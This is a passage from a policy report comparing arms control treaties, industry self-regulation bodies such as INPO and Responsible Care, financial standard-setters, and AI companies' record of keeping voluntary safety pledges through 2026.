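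Shared principles may also have helped. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the declaration with helping to create the conditions for the 1987 and 1991 treaties. Later governments have repeated the sentence, unintentionally testing this idea. Five nuclear powers, including Russia, endorsed it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The presidents of the United States, China and Russia endorsed it again in Shenzhen in November 2026, but announced no arms control talks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Vladimir Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply.

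A simpler explanation for the progress after 1985 is that Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending and tension with the West, so he agreed to both the declaration and the treaties. Some of the cuts did not need a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev replied within days with similar measures. These promises were specific but had no legal force and involved no inspections, and both countries removed thousands of warheads from service. How fully Russia later kept its promises is much less certain, partly because of the lack of inspections.

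START I gave each side the right to inspect the other's long-range weapons. Wasil and colleagues describe routine and short-notice inspections, a promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, and inspectors stationed around the clock at certain factories to check every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. A joint commission met several times a year to settle disputes. New START, signed in 2010, replaced the permanent inspectors with periodic visits and exchanges of data. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

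The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in over half a century (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did. Asked whether the two governments had agreed to do so, the White House spokeswoman replied "Not to my knowledge" (Tandon, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*, 2026). By late September, talks on a replacement had not begun (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

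One obstacle to a new nuclear treaty is that President Trump wants it to include China, which had at least 600 warheads at the start of 2026 and was adding about 100 a year. China refuses because its arsenal is still much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. New START worked while only those two arsenals mattered, but China's buildup made the treaty less attractive to renew. An agreement among today's frontier AI developers could likewise become less attractive if a newcomer caught up. On the day New START expired, the United States and Russia did agree to an easier step, resuming the high-level military dialogue they had suspended in 2021.

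### Autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without human control under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its members, who decide by consensus, adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons. Burkhalter (2026) reports in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* that by September 2026, after three more years of work, an expert group had also agreed on a definition and some basic principles. Neither these agreements nor the 2019 principles placed a new limit on any weapon.

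Brazil, Austria and five other countries wanted the review conference in November 2026 to open negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. *Killer robots* (Alabama Public Radio, 2026) reports that the United States instead proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, and that Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. Early on 21 November, 13 years after first deciding to take up the subject, members announced a compromise. Experts have two years to draft an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, but *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the campaign group Stop Killer Robots calling it a "watered-down mandate".

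Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) blames the consensus rule, which lets one country block what all the others want, and says that India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used it to prevent negotiations. In the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, a resolution on these weapons passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3.

However, the same convention, also working by consensus, produced a binding ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely. The Pentagon cancelled its main blinding laser programme at about the same time. Military powers lost little by giving up these weapons, but many of them expect autonomous weapons to decide future wars. On this view, the consensus rule only revealed a disagreement that would exist under any rule.

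After consensus talks on landmines produced only restrictions in 1996, a group of countries led by Canada negotiated a complete ban outside the convention, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997. The treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, decided to leave. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated in the same way could probably be binding and precise within a few years, but it would probably not include the countries that build most of these weapons.

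## Industry bodies and regulators' networks outside AI

A treaty reaches companies only through governments, whereas an industry body deals with them directly. The American chemical and nuclear industries each set up a scheme to police themselves after a disaster damaged the reputation of all their companies, with very different results. Bank supervisors and anti-money-laundering officials have written precise rules that most of the world has adopted, even though the rules have no legal force of their own.

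### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole industry suffered, because most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The share who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Canadian chemical makers launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership at the end of the decade.

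The American programme had ten broad principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures rather than results. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving a figure. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that a company could satisfy it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody.

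King and Lenox checked the results against government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type. Members started out dirtier than comparable non-members, and from 1990 they also improved more slowly, by 0.045 standard deviations a year, a small but statistically significant gap. A stricter method, which in effect relies on firms that joined or left during the period, also showed members improving more slowly, by 0.070, but there were so few such firms that this gap could have been due to chance.

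The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report progress. But after 1990 non-members sped up their yearly reductions by about 11 percentage points, and members by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's benefit.

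Selection is a problem here, as it was for treaties. Companies may have joined because they found pollution hard to cut and wanted advice or cover. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by looking at each company's other plants. If local pressure in New Jersey leads Dow Chemical to join, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. The final version of their analysis found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year.

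The same two researchers found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a drop of 69 percent. A different method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the figure at only 0.66. Both methods found that membership reduced accidents, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. One possible reason for the better result on accidents is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, so managers want to prevent it whatever their trade association does, while they have less reason of their own to act on steady emissions.

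Responsible Care may also have given companies what they wanted without making their plants cleaner. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed the others more after a major crisis in the industry, and less once Responsible Care existed. A company that suffers less from its rivals' accidents has less reason to press them to improve.

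In 2005 the association made outside certification mandatory, but this remedy for self-assessment changed little. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

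An early draft of the emissions study, by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), suggests two explanations. First, the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but a company with an excellent system could still set modest goals. Second, government rules covered 13 percent of the activities that Responsible Care required in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002, which left less for a voluntary programme to add. Audits of this kind can be useful, however. The draft cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, a similar international standard, in which certified plants cut their pollution more than others did.

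### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the American utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman later said that each utility was "a hostage of each other licensee", because an accident at one plant could close the rest.

INPO writes performance objectives for 15 areas of a plant's work. Its inspectors judge how well people run the plant, rather than using the objectives as a checklist, and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. The standards therefore leave a lot to judgement, but they work because the utilities have delegated that judgement to people they trust, much as the Sherman Act works because courts interpret it.

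In 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. It reported that an INPO inspection team of about 20 spent two weeks at a plant and watched its operators handle simulated emergencies. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies for that inspection alone. INPO paid industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected. The borrowed inspectors took what they learned back to their own companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, reports that INPO still reviews each plant about every two years but now sends smaller teams to plants that do well.

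Once a year INPO's president takes the chief executives into a private room and shows them the grade of every plant. In 2010 about 40 percent had a 1, the best grade, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. The head of a company with a 4 has to explain it on the spot. This puts pressure on poor performers, because the other executives understand the excuses and would share the consequences of an accident. At the dinner, which has a larger audience, INPO names only the plants with a 1. INPO keeps the grades secret from the public, which may make plant staff more candid but also prevents outsiders from checking whether a plant deserves its grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has criticised some inspections as too trusting and asked whether a body that the industry pays can be impartial.

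INPO's grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. The utilities insure their plants against damage through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sees INPO's evaluations and charges top-rated plants less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its cover. No utility had tried this as of 2010.

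The NRC is a backstop to the insurer and can close a plant. If INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules, it makes sure someone reports the breach. If a utility ignores its advice, INPO goes to the chief executive, then to the board, and can finally suspend the utility's membership.

INPO had to earn this authority. Some members challenged it in its first five years, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but the plant kept running for more than two years, until the NRC ordered it to shut in March 1987. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. After that, utilities took INPO much more seriously.

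INPO also does not lobby, whereas the American Petroleum Institute both lobbies for oil companies and writes their technical standards. The government adopted many of these standards as regulations. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which nearly every operator could already meet. Schmidt and Ockenfels's game had the same weakness, because the least willing negotiator set the minimum for everyone.

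The performance data look good. By 2010 American plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and the oil spill commission reports that radiation accident rates had fallen to a sixth of their earlier level. The NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its top performance category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) gives the previous year's figure as 85 of 94. The other reactors each had one or two problems of low safety significance.

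Nobody can say how much of this improvement is due to INPO. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare with, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Safety also partly pays for itself, because a 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses almost $1 million each day it is shut. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), even INPO's Jeff Place gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit.

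INPO has had failures as well. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. Years of visits by INPO and the NRC had not stopped the corrosion, which shows that both bodies can miss the same problem. A weaker NRC would probably weaken INPO too. The NRC is now revising its inspections under a presidential order to "reduce unnecessary burdens".

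### Bank capital and money laundering

The Basel Committee, which central banks and supervisors from rich countries formed after a German bank failed in 1974, has no power to make law. In 1988 it agreed that international banks should hold capital (shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb losses) worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. A $100 million loan to a company counted in full, so it required $8 million of capital. The same amount in home mortgages counted half, so it required $4 million, and rich countries' government bonds required none.

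More than 100 countries adopted the standard. The committee's own review found that the average capital ratio of large banks in its member countries rose from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996, though investors were also demanding safer banks by then.

Governments had strong reasons to join. In 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint capital standard and signalled that they might apply it to foreign banks. Japanese banks held less capital but needed access to the New York and London markets, and Japan soon agreed to a common rule. National regulators then wrote the standard into their own binding rules, so a bank that ignores it can lose its licence even though the standard is not binding between governments.

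Banks found ways around the original capital standard. It required as much capital for a loan to a very safe company as for a loan to a shaky one, so banks had a reason to sell the safe loans and keep the risky ones. A revised standard in 2004 let large banks estimate risk with their own models. When the committee later asked banks to assess the same imaginary loans, their estimates differed enough to turn a capital ratio of 10 percent into anything from 8 to 12 percent. Bear Stearns, an American investment bank, still held more capital than the standard required when it collapsed in March 2008. An AI rule that required more testing for more dangerous models, but let each developer estimate the danger, would likewise tempt developers to underestimate it.

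Since 2012 members of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision have reviewed one another's rules and published grades. In 2014 they found the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade. The finding had little effect, because no member was going to shut out Europe's banks. The United States, the EU and Britain all missed the January 2023 deadline for the committee's latest reforms, and the EU later postponed part of them because the United States had not acted.

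The Financial Action Task Force, which the leading industrial countries founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, has a stronger way to punish countries that fall short. It publishes 40 recommendations, such as requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Officials from other countries review each country's laws and, separately, how well those laws work in practice. Countries with serious gaps go on a public "grey list", and the worst go on a "black list".

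The task force cannot fine anyone, but banks elsewhere treat payments from a listed country as risky and check them more closely or refuse them. An International Monetary Fund working paper estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cuts a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP, although an earlier study of offshore financial centres found no average effect. Governments do respond to being listed. The first list named 15 jurisdictions in June 2000 and later grew to 23, all of which had changed their laws enough to be removed by October 2006.

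The task force reported in 2022 that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 percent a decade earlier, but that most did much less well at making them work. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies followed the rules. Posing as consultants who wanted an untraceable company, they emailed more than 3,700 of these firms in over 180 countries. Nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had faced years of pressure, obeyed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Pressure may therefore have worked where governments applied it, but the countries that ran the system applied less of it to themselves.

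### Which of these conditions hold for AI developers

These cases suggest that non-binding rules work best with few members who share a reputation, real inspections, a regulator that could step in, and consequences for being left out. King, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, adds a forum where members can change the rules as they learn. INPO had all of these and early Responsible Care had few, so comparing the two cannot show which mattered most. The certification studies narrow it down a little. When the chemical industry added outside auditors to check procedures but left the penalties mostly unchanged, researchers could not detect any improvement.

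AI developers are few enough to form a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Six companies signed the White House accord, while INPO had 26 utilities in 2010. But a utility needs a federal licence to open a reactor, whereas a new AI developer needs only money, chips and staff, and may be in China. Utilities also had little reason to keep secrets from each other when INPO began, because most sold power in their own territories at prices that regulators approved, so they lost no customers by helping a neighbour prevent breakdowns. AI developers compete for the same customers. Competition need not rule out cooperation, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says utilities kept sharing safety information after some of them began to compete, but the stakes are much higher for AI developers.

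AI developers share a reputation only in part. A catastrophe caused by one model would probably bring new laws for all of them, but after a smaller accident, a developer known for caution might win customers from the one responsible. Responsible Care is also a warning that companies with a shared reputation may put more effort into looking safe than into being safe.

AI developers would be harder to inspect than nuclear plants. INPO can borrow engineers from one utility to inspect another because their reactors are similar and their methods are rarely secret. An engineer from one AI company who spent two weeks inside another could come back with research worth billions. Michael Bromwich, who regulated American offshore drilling in 2010, raised the same worry about an oil industry version of INPO. Evaluators who work inside a developer but for none of its rivals would reduce this problem,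 but they would still lack INPO's long record of which habits come before an accident.

The case for backing an industry body with a regulator is strong. From 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest investment banks, including Bear Stearns, assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed". AI developers face some legal pressure, such as fines from the European Commission under the AI Act. But no American statute requires a developer to get a licence before it trains a model, so an American industry body that found a dangerous model could not rely on a regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to shut it down.

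AI developers have so far lost little by being excluded from an industry body. A body such as the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers set up, would struggle to punish a member itself, because competition law limits what rivals may do to one another. INPO largely avoids this problem because the insurer and the regulator impose the most serious penalties. The insurer's threat is credible partly because federal rules require each nuclear site to carry about $1 billion of property insurance. If governments required developers to insure against the harm their models could cause, or bought only from companies with a good grade, a developer would have much more to lose by staying out.

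## How AI companies have kept their voluntary pledges

Since 2023, AI companies have made several rounds of promises to governments about testing, securing and reporting on their models. None of these promises is binding, so companies that break one risk little more than their reputation. Because each round mixed precise promises with broad ones, the record can show which kind companies keep under these conditions, though not what difference legal force would have made.

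### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*. The promises included having people attack the companies' models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), marking AI-made images and sound, and guarding model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. How well the companies kept these commitments matters partly because President Trump's September 2026 accord closely resembles them, according to Sanger (2026) in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*.

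Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). For each company, two researchers independently looked for evidence in its own publications up to the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. A "no" means that they found no adequate public evidence that the company had kept the promise, so a company that kept a promise without publishing such evidence would also get a "no".

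| Signed | Score out of 100 | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Palantir 47, Cohere 43, Scale AI 40, Adobe 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13 |

The average company scored 53. Extra time probably explains little of the first group's lead over the second, since both had at least 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. Some later signatories hardly trained models of their own, so a promise to guard model weights made little sense for them. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so a high score may mean only that a company promised what it was already doing, as can happen with treaties.

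The scores do not show that companies kept specific promises better than broad ones.

| Promise | Wording | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | Specific | 16 |
| Advance AI safety research | Broad | 12 |
| Have outsiders red-team models | Specific | 8 |
| Report safety evaluations | Specific | 5 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Specific | 2 |
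| Empower trust and safety teams | Broad | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | Broad | 0 |

A company's score on a broad promise depends heavily on how the graders interpret the promise. Wang and colleagues gave the point for empowering a trust and safety team only if a company's documents identified such a team and indicated that it had enough resources or authority. They graded other vague promises more generously, giving credit for constructive steps even when the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

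Some of the specific promises are also hard to score. Marking AI-made content had the highest average of the eight commitments, 92 percent, but half of the companies made no models that produce images or sound, so they passed automatically. The other half averaged 84 percent. Model weight security had the lowest average, which Wang and colleagues report as 17 percent if Palantir gets no marks and 23 percent if it gets full marks. Either figure may be a poor measure of conduct, because the companies never promised to publish their security arrangements, and a detailed description could help a thief.

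The commitment on public reporting is a better test because outsiders can check it by reading what a company has published. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Both promises are specific and can be checked in this way, so the gap probably reflects what the companies did. Describing a model's abilities helps to sell it, whereas a report on its dangers may put customers off. Specific wording made it easier to see that companies had broken the promise to report safety evaluations, but it did not give them a reason to keep it.

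### The Seoul commitments

Unlike the White House commitments, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, had a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This promise is less strict than it sounds, because each company sets its own thresholds.

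About half of the 20 companies met the deadline. An early 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists ten companies with frameworks, plus xAI, which had published only a draft. By December 2025 METR counted 12, including xAI and Nvidia. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. If those two count as failures, as they do in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, eight of the 20 had broken the promise.

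The deadline probably did change some companies' behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit in Seoul, so promising to publish one required nothing new of them. But companies announced more than half of the 12 frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and several appeared in early February, just before or during the French summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon might have published eventually, especially with European rules on the way, but they probably would not all have done so within about a week of one another without the deadline. The companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty beyond criticism. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published a framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

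### What the frameworks left open

A company could keep the promise to publish a framework without committing itself to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The criteria are deliberately demanding, and those industries had decades to develop their methods. But a framework that combined the best existing provision on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of what the typical framework lacked was already in use somewhere in the AI industry.

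The frameworks did comparatively well at describing who decides whether to release a model and on what basis. They did badly at defining how much risk is too much, where every company scored below 25 percent. Companies often defined thresholds with words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. For the most expensive steps, such as pausing development, most companies wrote that they "may consider" acting or would act "as appropriate". No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

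These gaps weaken the promise not to deploy a model whose risks are intolerable. A company that defines the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result can always conclude that its model is below the threshold, and outsiders cannot show otherwise. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that companies hire outsiders to check whether they follow their own frameworks, and notes that Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had already promised to do so. Anthropic limited its review to whether it had followed its procedures, leaving out whether they had worked. The chemical industry's outside audits had much the same limit and made no detectable difference.

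Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, which can differ from what they do. Google DeepMind's framework scored 20 percent, one percentage point below Meta's, largely because it used more discretionary language. But the Future of Life Institute, which also assesses what companies do, rated Google DeepMind well above Meta in 2026.

### Late reports and missing thresholds

The best-known disputes concern model cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and how they tested it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was keeping them. The law firm Freshfields reports in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier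 AI* that the companies had agreed to be publicly transparent about how they carried out their commitments. That wording includes no deadline for reporting on a new model and leaves unclear whether an experimental release counts, so both sides could defend their positions.

The case against xAI is stronger. In its framework, xAI promised to share evaluation results, but as Stelling and colleagues note, it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Its draft framework also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. xAI dropped these thresholds from the final framework, published that August. Outsiders could tell that a model had crossed them because they were specific, which may give a company under pressure a reason to prefer vaguer ones.

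### When a company rewrites its own pledge

A company can also avoid breaking a pledge by changing it before it becomes hard to keep. Many recent changes concern rivals. In October 2024 Anthropic added a note to its framework saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

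The argument for such clauses is that restraint achieves little once a rival has released an equally dangerous model. This makes sense for deliberate misuse, because a terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one unguarded model. The argument is weaker for accidents, because if each careless developer adds a separate chance of losing control of a model, one company's caution still reduces the risk, whatever its rivals do.

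Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the industry lower its standards together. The rival clauses resemble the common minimum in Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment because the least willing party can lower what everyone does. But a player in the experiment could also raise what everyone else had to do by offering more, whereas a developer that strengthens its safeguards under the rival clauses places no new duty on anyone.

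Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 the policy had used if-then commitments, which required Anthropic to adopt stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote in the original text that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

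The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of its plans now appear in a published roadmap of goals, which Anthropic (2026) describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade itself on. It also promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Under an appendix on commitments related to competitors, Anthropic would still delay development, but only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4.

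Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had expected a model crossing a threshold to be a clear event that could persuade other companies and governments to act, but the tests turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either, and a longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Barrett and Dannenberg's students faced a similar problem and stopped keeping their pledges when nobody knew where the danger began.

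Anthropic also said it could not meet the highest levels alone. It cited a RAND report, which found that stopping theft by the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would step in by then, but they had moved slowly. It considered defining the later levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat their purpose. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition".

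Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. These critics ask why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic could not keep one.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it announced and explained the change. But the promise to pause was valuable only if it would hold when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic removed it as that moment approached. The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's commitment in Seoul, made to governments and not just its own board, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Anthropic could correctly reply that the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds, but this also means that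 the text guaranteed little.

The first years of the policy were more encouraging. Anthropic says the policy led it to build filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It began using the filters in May 2025, though earlier that month it had narrowed the matching security standard, which no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the relevant systems. Anthropic also says its example led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Anthropic kept the promises it had defined in detail and could keep on its own. The promises it dropped were mostly undefined, and it thought keeping them would require its rivals or governments to act too.

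According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model nears a dangerous threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

At about the same time, the companies became more willing to talk about pausing together. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The institute points out that all three would stop only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None has said what should trigger a pause or who would decide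 when it ends. Companies in a prisoners' dilemma are expected to refuse to restrain themselves alone, so these statements are more credible than the old promises. However, they require nothing of any company until someone negotiates the remaining terms.

### The 2026 ratings

The Future of Life Institute published its latest grades in July 2026. Seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June.

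| Company | Grade | Signed the Seoul commitments | Framework published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | No | No |
| xAI | F | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | Yes | No |

Signing a pledge is a weak predictor of these grades, since Alibaba did not sign but did better than two companies that did. Publishing a framework is a better predictor, though xAI published one and still failed. The four companies that published a framework and passed are also among the richest developers, so they may have better safety practices simply because they can pay for more staff.

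The grades are an opinion about overall safety and cover much more than whether companies keep their promises, including military work and results on safety benchmarks. The institute also campaigns on these issues, and one of its indicators is whether a company's staff have endorsed a call it organised to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The institute relies mostly on what companies publish and cannot verify their claims. For example, Anthropic and Meta told it that they had substantially implemented their frameworks, but nobody outside the companies has confirmed this.

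### Reporting and sharing information

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued the Hiroshima code of conduct, which lists 11 broad actions for developers of advanced AI. Companies signed the White House and Seoul commitments but not this code. Since February 2025 they have been able to fill in a common questionnaire on matters such as risk assessment, security and incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes their answers in full. Because the questions are the same for every company, readers can compare companies more easily than by searching through their separate publications.

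Of the nine companies in the institute's index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have submitted reports. Being based outside the G7 may explain why the three Chinese companies have not, but Meta, xAI and Mistral are based in G7 countries. The three companies that reported were already the most open of the nine, so the questionnaire has mostly collected information from those who least needed prompting. The process resembles pledge and review, except that it does not include grading the answers.

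Companies have a stronger reason to share warnings with each other, because a developer that tells its rivals about a new way to steal or manipulate models can expect similar warnings in return. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum reported in February 2026 that they had done so, but the institute notes that it did not say which companies had shared anything or what kinds of incident they had covered. Outsiders also cannot tell how many warnings the members exchanged.

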